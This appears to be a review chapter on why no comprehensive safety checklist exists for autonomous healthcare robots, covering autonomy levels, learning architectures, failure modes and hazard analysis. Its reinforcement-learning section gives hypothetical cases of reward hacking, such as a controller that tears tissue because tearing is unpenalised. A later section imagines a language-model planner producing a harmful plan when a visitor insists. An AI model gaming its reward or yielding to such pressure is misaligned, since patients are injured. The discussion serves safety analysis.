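# Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Robots in Healthcare: Why There Is No Comprehensive Checklist

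## Healthcare robots, autonomy and the meaning of safety

Healthcare robots are machines that move instruments, patients, supplies or themselves during medical treatment or personal care. Riek (2017), in *Healthcare Robotics*, defined robots as "physically embodied systems capable of enacting physical change in the world" and added that they typically use sensor data to make decisions. Their ability to cause physical change separates them from medical software. A program that misreads a scan harms a patient only if someone acts on the result, whereas a robot working from the same misreading can cut or press on its own.

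Healthcare robots vary widely. In surgery, a robot such as the TSolution One mills the bone of a hip or knee to a planned shape while the surgeon watches. An ultrasound robot sweeps a probe across the skin of the abdomen, pressing only as hard as it must to get a clear image. In rehabilitation, a powered exoskeleton supports the legs of someone relearning to walk. A personal-care robot may help a nurse lift a person from a wheelchair into bed. According to US figures cited by Riek, hospital, home-care and ambulance workers who move patients suffer muscle and joint injuries at three to five times the national average. Hospital transport robots fetch supplies and take away waste, ideally without touching anyone.

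Even the classification of healthcare robots is unsettled. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) divided the field into surgical, assistive and service robots. They complained that definitions vary so much that it is unclear whether some devices fall under medical-device law or standards for non-medical personal-care machines.

### From sensing to motion

Nearly all of these robots follow the same steps as the ultrasound robot. It senses with a camera that views the patient, a force sensor that measures the pressure on the probe, and the probe itself, which produces an image. State estimation software then combines these readings into a best guess about the present situation, such as where the skin surface lies and whether the patient has just moved. Planning software selects an action, such as sliding the probe two centimetres towards the ribs. Finally, the motor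 controllers carry out the action, and the sensors register the result.

"Robotic reasoning" means the middle of this chain, state estimation and planning, and doesn't imply human thought. A robot can go wrong at this stage even when every motor and sensor works, because the motors will precisely carry out whatever plan they are given. The reasoning involves more than geometry. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, point out that a robot's next action rarely depends on a single observation: a warning about image quality, a movement by the patient, an earlier diagnosis and a present symptom may all affect whether it should continue, repeat a step, slow down or ask for a person.

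### Levels of autonomy

Robots differ in how much of the chain runs without a person. The usual scale comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), which noted that medical robots, unlike road vehicles, had no defined levels of automation, and proposed six.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A teleoperated surgical robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
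| 1, robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control and the robot guides or steadies | A surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", software limits on where a tool may go |
| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a task and the robot performs it | The surgeon marks where a running suture should go and the robot sews it |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the person selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts itself |
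| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under an attending surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | No person needed | A robotic surgeon able to perform an entire operation |

Between Levels 1 and 2, the operator's control changes from continuous to discrete, so the operator starts, watches and intervenes but no longer steers. In 2017, Yang and colleagues described Level 5 as science fiction. A different group, Yang, Kang and colleagues, report in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) that nobody has reached it yet.

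Robots on the market are mostly at the bottom of the scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) screened 37,981 records from databases of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. It graded 42 of them at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The three at Level 3 were a prostate biopsy robot, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, and the TSolution One. Only 19 of the 49 had accompanying clinical test data, including all three at Level 3. The review's scale starts at 1, so its Level 1 includes purely teleoperated robots that Yang and colleagues would have put at 0. If anything, the review therefore overstates the typical robot's autonomy.

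There seems to be no newer count of this kind. An August 2026 review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, still relies on the figures from Lee and colleagues. The total has certainly changed, because the FDA has cleared further systems from the manufacturers CMR and Medtronic (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*), but the general picture is probably the same. Surgeons have used Intuitive's teleoperated da Vinci robots in more than 20 million procedures, and the company describes supervised autonomy as a longer-term vision (Intuitive, 2026). *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a research project on removing kidney tumours, describes autonomous surgery as still largely an academic pursuit. The count also excludes ultrasound, rehabilitation, care and transport robots, because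 Lee and colleagues looked only at surgery.

The grades are open to dispute, and those given to bone-cutting robots differ widely. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, grade robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. In dentistry, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns Level 2 to robots that prepare the jawbone for an implant according to a plan and under supervision. Much of the disagreement comes from combining several questions into one number. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains, the international technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 separates the questions of who generates an option, who selects it, who executes it and who monitors the execution. With the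 TSolution One, software generates the plan, the surgeon approves it, the robot cuts and the surgeon monitors. Graders will reach different levels depending on whether they give more weight to the planning or the cutting.

A robot's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure, and Yang and colleagues observed that Level 3 can mean very different things in a home-assistance robot and a surgical one. A Level 1 robot near an artery may be more dangerous than a Level 4 robot delivering linen. A safety checklist for any one level would have to cover machines with almost nothing in common except how they divide the work with a person.

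### Five ways to produce a robot's decisions

Two robots at the same level can reach their decisions in quite different ways. The term "learning architecture" refers to how a robot's decision-making comes about, even if the robot does no learning. There are five main types, and robots often combine them.

- In a hand-programmed robot, engineers write the rules and equations that turn sensor readings into movements. Most of the autonomy that Lee and colleagues found in cleared surgical robots is of this sort: the controller compares the tool's measured position with the intended one and corrects the difference.
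- With labelled data, developers show a model many examples that people have marked, such as images with the blood vessels outlined, until it can mark new ones. The model usually supplies the state estimate, and conventional code plans the movement.
- In imitation learning, developers record people doing the task and train the controller to reproduce their actions. One research system, SRT-H, does this in two layers for surgery, as a "hierarchical" policy that *ArthroCut* (2026) describes as conditioned on language, meaning that instructions in words steer the choice of the next step.
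- In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. For a catheter robot the reward might include points for approaching a blood clot and a penalty for pushing against the vessel wall.
- A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In a robot it may serve as a language-model planner, which turns an instruction into a sequence of actions, or as a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements.

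Learned components are still rare in the operating room. Lee and colleagues found two cleared robots whose FDA filings reported machine learning, for tasks such as moving the endoscope camera and aligning the robot with the patient's anatomy. Manufacturers' websites advertised machine learning in three more, but the FDA summaries did not mention it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a scoping review that found no human trials of reinforcement learning. How a controller was developed matters for safety because each architecture tends to fail in its own way, so a test that exposes the faults of one can miss those of another.

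### Safety, reliability and two kinds of checking

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to patients, staff and bystanders. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, for a stated time under stated conditions. The two are different, though people often treat them as one. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, illustrates the difference with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A relief valve does more for safety, even on a tank with thinner walls.

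A bone-milling robot could be reliable, following its plans to within half a millimetre in every operation for years, and still be unsafe the whole time. It might determine its position from a marker that the surgical team fixes to the patient's leg, with no check in its specification that the marker is still tight. If the marker worked loose, the robot would cut as accurately as before, but in the wrong place.

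A robot can be unreliable but safe. One example would be a slow, light hospital cart that halts whenever its sensor readings disagree. It abandons one delivery in five, but its failures have never done more than make someone fetch the linen on foot.

The cart can safely stop when it detects a fault because standing still in a corridor does little harm. Stopping during surgery can injure the patient, and Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch list surgical robots that power down in mid-operation among the causes of injury and death. A checklist rule that robots must stop when they detect a fault is therefore about right for the cart but may be badly wrong for a robot holding a blood vessel closed.

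Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. The milling robot would pass, because its specification requires half a millimetre and the robot achieves it. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification also serves the clinical need safely. The milling robot would fail, but only if the tests included a loose marker. Learned components make verification harder. *Safety* points out that machine-learned models have no meaningful functional specification, since nobody can write down in full what counts as, for example, a vessel in an image. It advises designers to treat every such model as unreliable and to build the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do not cause accidents.

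### Three things called a checklist

The word "checklist" refers to at least three different documents in this field, with different readers.

Staff use a bedside list at the moment of care. Before the milling robot starts, a nurse might confirm aloud that the marker is tight, the plan belongs to this patient and the emergency stop is within reach. Such a list is meant to prevent mistakes in using the robot, on the assumption that its design is sound.

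Engineers use a list of hazards when designing a robot. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a blade moving near an unseen vessel. For each hazard, the engineers look for the specific ways a component or system could go wrong and cause it, called failure modes. *Safety* notes that standards in well-understood fields often list common hazards, that most of these lists were written before machine learning was widespread, and that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

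A conformity list sets out what a manufacturer must show to a regulator or certifier. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported that in September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft of what it wants to see in applications for surgical robots, including criteria for delay between command and movement, control of instrument motion, cybersecurity, sterilisation and training. The draft does not cover autonomous robots, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a summary from the insurer Medmarc. Researchers propose shorter lists with a similar purpose. *The robotic PIANO* calls for seven statements about each automated function: where it is meant to work, what conditions it needs, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands control back to a person, who may override it and who is accountable for it.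 These questions are sensible, but a manufacturer could answer all seven honestly and still have a dangerous robot, because the list sets no threshold for an acceptable answer.

All three kinds of list exist, and some are good. But nobody has produced a comprehensive safety checklist, meaning a single list of items that, if all were satisfied, would justify calling any healthcare robot of a stated class safe to use. An item can be necessary and well worth checking even if the whole list is not sufficient. It may still be possible to show that one particular robot is acceptably safe for one operation in one hospital. A safety case is meant to do this, using a structured argument backed by evidence about that specific system and use.

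A comprehensive checklist becomes harder to write as it covers a broader class of robots. A list might come close to being enough for a single model of linen cart on a single ward. A list for "surgical robots" would have to cover hair transplants and heart valves, and both hand-written code and learned controllers. Yang and colleagues called the range of tasks, environments, technology and risk in medical robotics "practically limitless". Researchers and clinicians are still asking for a common way to measure these machines, which is a more modest goal. According to the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), participants in a recent US workshop agreed that the field urgently needs standardised evaluation.

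## Theory: how a robot's learning architecture shapes its failures

Healthcare robots mostly fail in different ways, which makes it harder to find a common way to measure them. Knowing how a robot reaches its decisions is often enough to work out how it could go wrong before anyone runs a test. This kind of theory identifies possible failures and explains them, but it doesn't predict how often a hospital should expect them.

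### Hand-programmed robots

A hand-programmed robot does what its code specifies, so its failures typically begin in the specification or in the measurements that the code treats as correct. For example, the surgeon plans the bone-milling robot's cut in the coordinates of a scan, but the robot moves in the coordinates of the operating room. In a step called registration, software finds a rotation R and a shift t that map each point p in the scan to its position in the room, Rp + t. The robot then applies the same R and t to every point in the plan.

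An error in t moves the whole cut by the same amount, but the displacement from an error in R grows with distance from the centre of the rotation, by about 1.7 mm per degree for every 100 mm. If the rotation is one degree out and the bone surface is 150 mm from that centre, the cut lands 2.6 mm from where the surgeon planned it. That is about five times the robot's half-millimetre tolerance and, as with the loose marker, the arm's own sensors would not detect the error.

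Specifications also fail when they leave cases out. Code that treats the body as rigid suits a clamped thigh bone but not a liver, which moves with each breath and changes shape under an instrument. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) observes that traditional autonomous surgical systems typically serve one task, such as suturing or moving the endoscope, in one environment and do not generalise to others.

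A narrow program has the advantage of resting on relatively few assumptions, and engineers can read the code to find where each one enters. The same input also tends to produce the same error in every copy of the robot, so when one hospital finds a fault, others can look for it. This architecture suits a checklist best, but the list will still lack any assumption that nobody noticed making.

### Models trained on labelled data

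Suppose a model marks blood vessels in the camera image so that conventional code can steer around them. Developers train it by choosing the version with the lowest average error on m labelled examples:

(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, h(xᵢ) is the model's answer, yᵢ is the correct label and L is the penalty for the difference between them. The developers want a low error on future patients, but the formula covers only the examples they already have. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes how a model can have a low error on those examples and still fail patients. The examples may come from a different population or setting than the patients, which is called distribution shift, and the developers may have no way of knowing the right distribution. Even if the examples come from the right place, very few will cover rare situations, where the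 output depends mostly on assumptions built into the type of model. A good average over thousands of images also does not help a patient whose image the model misreads.

The penalty L is also a problem because it usually measures error rather than harm. A model that misses a thin artery altogether may get fewer pixels wrong than one that draws a large vein slightly too wide.

A model can be most confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. For example, the vessel model might rely partly on redness. If arteries and other tissue are hardest to tell apart at medium redness in the training images, the model places its decision boundary there and becomes more confident further away from it. When a bleed covers the tissue during an operation and makes the image redder than any in the training set, the image falls far from the boundary, and the model labels the blood an artery with near-total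 confidence.

Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that distance from the boundary means little in regions without training data. This undermines a common safeguard called the reject option, in which a model declines to answer and passes the case to a person. The model usually does this only when its confidence is low, so it would not pass on the flooded image. They recommend sending any rare combination of features to a person, however confident the model is. But a robot that must react within milliseconds cannot wait for a person to review the case, and its only option may be to stop in a reasonable way.

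They also argue that a learned component in a machine such as a surgical robot has so many possible outcomes that it is nearly impossible to list them all, let alone quantify how bad each would be. An engineer can write a checklist that includes "test in poor lighting" and "test with smoke", but it will never cover every condition.

### Imitation learning

A controller that imitates surgeons learns from the situations that surgeons get into. Skilled surgeons seldom let a needle slip halfway out of the gripper, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover when it happens. A small error by the controller may therefore lead to a state absent from the demonstrations. Its next action is then closer to a guess and may take it further from the situations it learned from.

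Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell derived a limit on the resulting damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the limit and presents a remedy. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the controller picks a wrong action with average probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. The controller's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

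Over T steps, the chance that the controller ever leaves the expert's path is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may do badly on every remaining step, up to T in all. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the controller is right 99.9% of the time on the expert's path. The bound is then 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

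In the remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), developers train a controller on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. The expert then supplies the right action for each situation the controller reached, and the developers add these examples to the data, retrain and repeat. Ross and colleagues showed that the extra cost of the best resulting controller is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on this wider set of situations. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is about 1 and ε is still 0.001, the term that grows with task length, uTε, is about 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

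Both bounds are worst-case limits on the expected extra cost, so a real controller may do far better. But Ross and colleagues note that on some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically, as the T²ε bound allows.

If a surgical robot drops a needle on a flat surface, an expert can pick it up, and u is small. If it cuts an artery, the expert cannot undo the cut. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and expert correction no longer improves on the T²ε bound. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most harmful mistakes. DAgger also requires a half-trained controller to make mistakes while the expert watches, which is acceptable on a plastic model of an organ but not on a patient.

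Theorists have since disagreed about how serious the compounding is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth if developers train with a logarithmic penalty based on the probability the controller gave to the expert's action. For an expert who follows one fixed rule throughout, the growth is then only linear in T. The proof assumes that the controller can represent the expert's behaviour. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not worsen as the tasks got longer.

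Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result. A robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions and will almost never match a surgeon's movement exactly, so its error has to be measured by how far off each action is. The researchers constructed problems in which this error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps out disturbances. The result applies to controllers that learn from demonstrations alone and whose output varies smoothly with the situation, without complex randomness.

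The results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions. The simulated walker moved continuously and its errors did not grow exponentially, so such growth is possible but not the rule, and there are ways to avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the controller committed to several movements at a time (action chunking), and proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both ideas. The method in *RaC* (2025) directly addresses the gap in the data by having people demonstrate recoveries and corrections as skills in their own right.

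The T²ε bound can be too loose to help designers of surgical robots. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data recorded at 30 frames a second and allowed up to 40 seconds per attempt, which is 1,200 steps if each frame counts as one. If ε were 0.001, the bound would be 1,440, which is more than the worst possible cost of 1,200.

Their experiments do illustrate how a controller first leaves the expert's path. They trained controllers for a da Vinci research robot to pick up a needle and to cut a clipped duct or artery, as in gallbladder removal. When tested on animal tissue, controllers trained only on artificial models often misjudged depth or headed for the wrong tube. Doubling the needle demonstrations on a practice pad from 500 to 1,000 raised success slightly on the pad but lowered it on tissue. This is distribution shift, which also affects models trained on labelled data,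 but here the error also changes what the controller encounters next.

Designers also cannot rely on a controller's own uncertainty to warn of failure. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm that went off when three controllers trained for the same task disagreed. It caught 32% of 320 failed attempts. When blood obscured the camera images in simulation, it went off in three of 40 failed attempts. This is likely because controllers with the same gaps in their training can make the same mistake.

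### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the typical failure is a controller that earns a high reward in a way its designers never wanted. Suppose a robot has to pull back a flap of tissue so the surgeon can see beneath it. The designers give it one point for each percent of the hidden area it exposes and subtract one point per second. A gentle pull exposes 80% in ten seconds and scores 80 − 10 = 70. A hard pull exposes 95% in four seconds and scores 95 − 4 = 91. The hard pull tears the tissue one time in five, but the reward includes no penalty for tearing, so training produces a controller that pulls hard.

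A penalty for tearing can be too small or too large. At 100 points per tear, the hard pull loses 20 points on average and scores 71, still one more than the gentle pull, so a robot trained to maximize its score pulls hard and injures one patient in five. If even a gentle pull tears the tissue once in a hundred attempts, a penalty of 10,000 points per tear lowers its average score to −30, and the robot scores highest by leaving the tissue alone.

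No single penalty is obviously right, since choosing one means deciding how much exposure is worth a given risk of injury. The penalty also applies only if something detects the tear, so the controller receives no penalty for a rip on the underside of the flap, out of the camera's view.

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) gives a household example of the problem. A robot earns a reward for putting a cup of water in the right place but no penalty for spilling water on nearby electronics. A sensible person would move the electronics first. Bharadhwaj argues that such precautions are unlikely to emerge from a reward for the task alone, and that it is difficult to write objectives that produce them. The argument rests on examples rather than an experiment, but the arithmetic of the tissue robot leads to the same conclusion.

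Exploration is also dangerous because the controller tries some bad actions. According to Bharadhwaj, even methods designed for safety typically satisfy their safety constraints only after training has converged, or allow some failures during training, unless they make extra assumptions about the environment. Training in simulation keeps those failures away from patients.

Training in simulation also creates a gap between the simulator and the body, which optimisation can make worse. Suppose the simulated tissue tears at a force of 3 newtons. Pulling harder exposes more tissue, so the controller learns to pull at 2.8 newtons, which never causes a tear in the simulator. A patient whose tissue is weak from radiotherapy might tear at 2 newtons, and the same pull would injure that patient every time. A cautious programmer would have left a wide margin below the limit, but training removed it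 because the reward gave no credit for keeping one.

### Language-model planners

A large language model learns to produce likely text, and a likely plan is often a good one because people have written down how to do many things. But *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, notes that completing a physical task depends on changes in objects and contact, and that a plausible sequence of actions does not prove these have occurred.

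Suppose a visitor asks a ward robot to take a glass of water to the patient in bed 4. The planner produces four steps: pick up the glass from the bedside table, fill it, carry it to the patient and hand it over. The plan reads well, but there may be no glass on that table. The plan would then be ungrounded, meaning that it refers to something that isn't there. The patient may also have trouble swallowing after a stroke and be allowed only thickened drinks. If this restriction is in the medical record but nobody has supplied it to the planner, the plan violates it, and the planner had no way to prevent that. Even if the planner has the information and rejects the request, the visitor may insist that a single glass won't hurt. The planner may then produce the plan anyway, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

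Filters for harmful language would miss all of this because the request contains no harmful words. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, warns that checks on text do not establish whether an action respects the limits of the robot's joints, hardware or surroundings. It calls for "action-feasibility alignment", which means testing each proposed action against physical constraints as well as checking its meaning. In a hospital, the test would also have to include clinical constraints, which vary between patients and sometimes change from hour to hour.

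One advantage of this architecture is that the plan is in words, so a nurse who reads "fill the glass" before the robot moves has a chance to stop it.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model produces no text for the nurse to read. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the controller receives a task label and images from the endoscope and a camera on the instrument. It returns eight numbers: three for how far to move, four for how to rotate and one for how wide to open the jaws. None of these numbers represents an anatomical structure such as the cystic duct. If the controller misidentifies the artery as the duct, the first visible sign may be the scissors moving towards the artery.

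A robot with separate components would give more warning. Its vision model would outline the region it classified as the duct, and the surgeon could see if the outline was in the wrong place before the robot moved. Engineers can try to recover such information from a vision-language-action model, but it isn't part of the normal output. Models that don't use language can be opaque in the same way. One of the three controllers Chen and colleagues tested was a plain imitation learner with no language model, and its output had the same form.

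These models also share some problems with other architectures. Developers usually adapt them to a robot with demonstrations, so their errors can compound. The models take instructions in words, so an ambiguous or harmful instruction can misdirect them. Their broad pretraining might, however, help them handle unfamiliar scenes.

The evidence on that benefit is mixed. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four controllers at following a surgeon's suture and found that π0, a general-purpose vision-language-action model, handled changes of background best. But π0 did relatively poorly in the tests by Chen and colleagues, who suggest that general robot pretraining may be insufficient for precise surgical work. The two groups used different robots and tasks, which may explain the difference. A designer therefore can't rely on broad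 pretraining in place of a test on the actual task.

### Errors that cross between components

Combining architectures in one robot adds failures that none of them has alone. For example, a robot may have to keep a blade away from a blood vessel. Its vision model locates the vessel to within 2 mm and its arm follows commands to within 1.5 mm, as their specifications require. The planner, written by a third team, keeps the blade 3 mm from the vessel's estimated position. If both errors are at their maximum and bring the blade closer to the vessel, the blade ends up half a millimetre inside the vessel wall, even though each component would pass a checklist that tested it separately.

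*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from outside medicine, in which a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the street. The taxi's perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over instead of staying still. Pulling over is a sensible response to many incidents, but it was wrong here, where the planner was acting on a false description of events.

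Outdated information can cause similar trouble. In some tests, Chen and colleagues gave the controller an explicit estimate of the needle's position, taken from the first video frame and never updated. The estimate improved average success on every surface. But if the needle moved after the first frame, the controller would still be using the old position, with nothing to distinguish it from a current one.

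When a task is divided between layers, it can also fail even though each part succeeds. An upper layer may choose the next surgical step while a lower layer performs it. If the upper layer chooses "cut" before anyone has placed the clips, the lower layer may still perform the cut flawlessly. Huang and colleagues cite earlier surgical research that distinguishes execution errors from procedural errors. Their monitor checks for badly executed movements, and they leave procedural checks to future work.

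Investigators then struggle to find the cause. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. The missed grasp looks the same in each case, so engineers need recordings from the separate components to identify the cause.

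### Robots that keep learning

Everything so far assumes that the controller stays the same after testing. If it changes, evidence collected for the old version may not apply to the new one. Adding data from one hospital could improve performance there but damage a skill that another hospital depends on. Bharadhwaj mentions this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, where a neural network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Gao and colleagues therefore separate training a new version from releasing it, and validate it in between.

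A robot's behaviour can also change without retraining. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can store records or skills in memory and use them later without any change to the model's parameters. Suppose the ward robot saves a note that the patient in bed 4 likes water with her tablets, and a week later a different patient is in bed 4. The software version is still the one that passed its tests, so checking the version number against a checklist would not reveal the outdated note.

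Rehabilitation robots pose a subtler problem because the patient also adapts. An exoskeleton might reduce its support for a weak leg when the wearer walks faster. If the wearer has gained speed by relying on the stronger leg, the robot withdraws help from the leg that still needs it. The wearer then relies on the stronger leg even more, walking speed holds steady, and the robot registers this as further progress. The robot and the patient could each pass a separate test, but the harmful pattern would appear only over weeks of use together.

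### Could there be a shared core list?

A reasonable objection to this emphasis on architecture is that some hazards don't depend on it. Too much force injures a patient whether the command came from hand-written code or a neural network. Any robot can lose power, and any camera can freeze. Perhaps these common hazards could form a core list for every healthcare robot, with a short supplement for each architecture.

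Force, power and sensor faults arise from the robot's physical body, and some safeguards work regardless of what produces the commands, such as a mechanical clutch that slips above a certain force. Huang and colleagues, whose monitor is itself a learned model, accept that dedicated checks may be enough for simple sensor faults such as a frozen camera. Standards already cover some of these hazards. Feng and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can withstand.

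A shared list of hazards would not settle the hard decisions. "Limit the force" needs a number, and a force that a patient wouldn't notice on the forearm could tear the bowel. "Respond safely to power loss" is just as indefinite, because the safe response, including whether to stop, depends on the robot.

The tests would also differ. An engineer looking for excess force might feed a hand-programmed robot a wrong position, but should check whether a reinforcement-learning robot earns more reward by pulling harder. Even a frozen camera can be hard to detect. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, each repeated image looked normal by itself, and two detectors that judged one moment at a time caught at most one of ten failures. Their own monitor, which follows a short sequence, caught nine or ten, depending on the camera. A simple rule that looks for identical frames might have done as well,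 but a designer has to think of including it.

The core's larger weakness is what it leaves out. Huang and colleagues tested 20 failure modes and classed six as sensing or actuation anomalies. The other 14 involved poor grasps, wrong positions and disturbances in the scene, such as a stray needle. A force limit might catch a few of those. Researchers chose these 20 for an experiment, so the proportion doesn't measure how common each kind is in hospitals, but it does show how much can go wrong while the basic equipment works. The controllers in *SurgVIL* headed for the wrong tube because of an error in choosing the target, which a robot can make with its power on, its camera running and its force within limits.

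So a shared core is feasible and worth having, as long as nobody treats it as sufficient. The supplements for each architecture would have to address most faulty decisions. The table below suggests starting points for these supplements. Its pairings follow from the mechanisms, but nobody has measured how often each check succeeds.

| Architecture | Typical failure | Warning sign | Check most likely to catch it |
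|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-programmed | A hidden assumption is false, such as a correct alignment between scan and patient | The same offset at every landmark | Touch known points on the patient with the tool and compare them with the scan |
| Labelled data | A confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar image | Images unlike the training set, even when confidence is high | Test on other hospitals, patients and conditions, and screen for unfamiliar images |
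| Imitation learning | Small errors lead to states absent from the demonstrations | Movements or camera views that depart from the demonstrations | Run the whole task from deliberately disturbed starting points |
| Reinforcement learning | A high reward earned by harmful means | Force or tissue damage rises along with the reward | Measure harm separately from reward, on tissue that varies in strength |
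| Language-model planner | A plausible plan that ignores the room, the robot's limits or the patient's condition | A step that depends on an object or permission nobody has confirmed | Compare every step with sensor data, physical limits and the medical record |
| Vision-language-action model | Movement towards the wrong target, with no plan to inspect | Often none before the robot moves | Test with look-alike targets and reworded instructions, and add an independent monitor |
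| Layered system | Tolerable errors in separate components add up | Components disagree about a position or a time | Inject faults between components and test the whole robot |
| System that keeps learning | An update or stored memory breaks something that worked | Behaviour changes although the task and hardware have not | Repeat the full set of tests before each release, and review what the robot has stored |

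## Hazard analysis: finding dangers before the robot is built

Knowing how an architecture tends to fail helps a designer decide where to look, but someone still has to examine the particular robot and list what could go wrong. Engineers call this hazard analysis, and they can start it while the robot is only a diagram and changes are cheap. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, and the results often become evidence in a safety case.

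*Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) describes three approaches that differ in where they start. In inductive methods, analysts start with a small failure and trace its consequences. In deductive methods, they start with a harmful event and look for its causes. In exploratory methods, they ask "what if?" about each part of the system.

### Failure tables and fault trees

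Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the most common inductive method. A team lists the ways each component or step could fail, then scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number". The table below shows an example for the arm of an ultrasound robot, with invented scores.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
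|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force sensor reads low | Probe presses too hard | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Camera image freezes | Arm follows an outdated skin position | 6 | 3 | 5 | 90 |
| Brake slips when power fails | Arm drops onto the patient | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Cable works loose | Arm stops in mid-scan | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

The force sensor ranks first, which seems reasonable because nothing in the robot would show that the reading was wrong. But the most severe failure, the falling arm, ranks below a frozen camera. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why such rankings are unsound. The scores only put failures in order. A score of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying scores gives a number with no clear meaning. In the table, one more point of severity would add 32 to the sensor's total but only 6 to the brake's.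 Rankings also depend on who does the scoring. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, a study of a radiotherapy technique, the rankings varied between professions and between the two institutions.

Shebl and colleagues also checked what FMEA teams leave out. Two teams at English hospitals analysed the use of two antibiotics, and the researchers compared the results with 22 incidents that staff of the same hospital trust had reported over the previous three years. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports, which neither team had thought of. The sample is small, but the omission is, if anything, more worrying because giving antibiotics is much more familiar than working with a new robot.

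A fault tree works backwards from a harmful event, joining its possible causes with AND and OR. The ultrasound probe might press too hard if the force sensor reads low AND a protective clutch sticks, OR if the software sets too high a force for this patient. Suppose the sensor reads low in one scan in 1,000 and the clutch sticks in one in 100. If the faults are independent, both happen in one scan in 100,000. If a single knock can damage both parts, the faults could coincide far more often.

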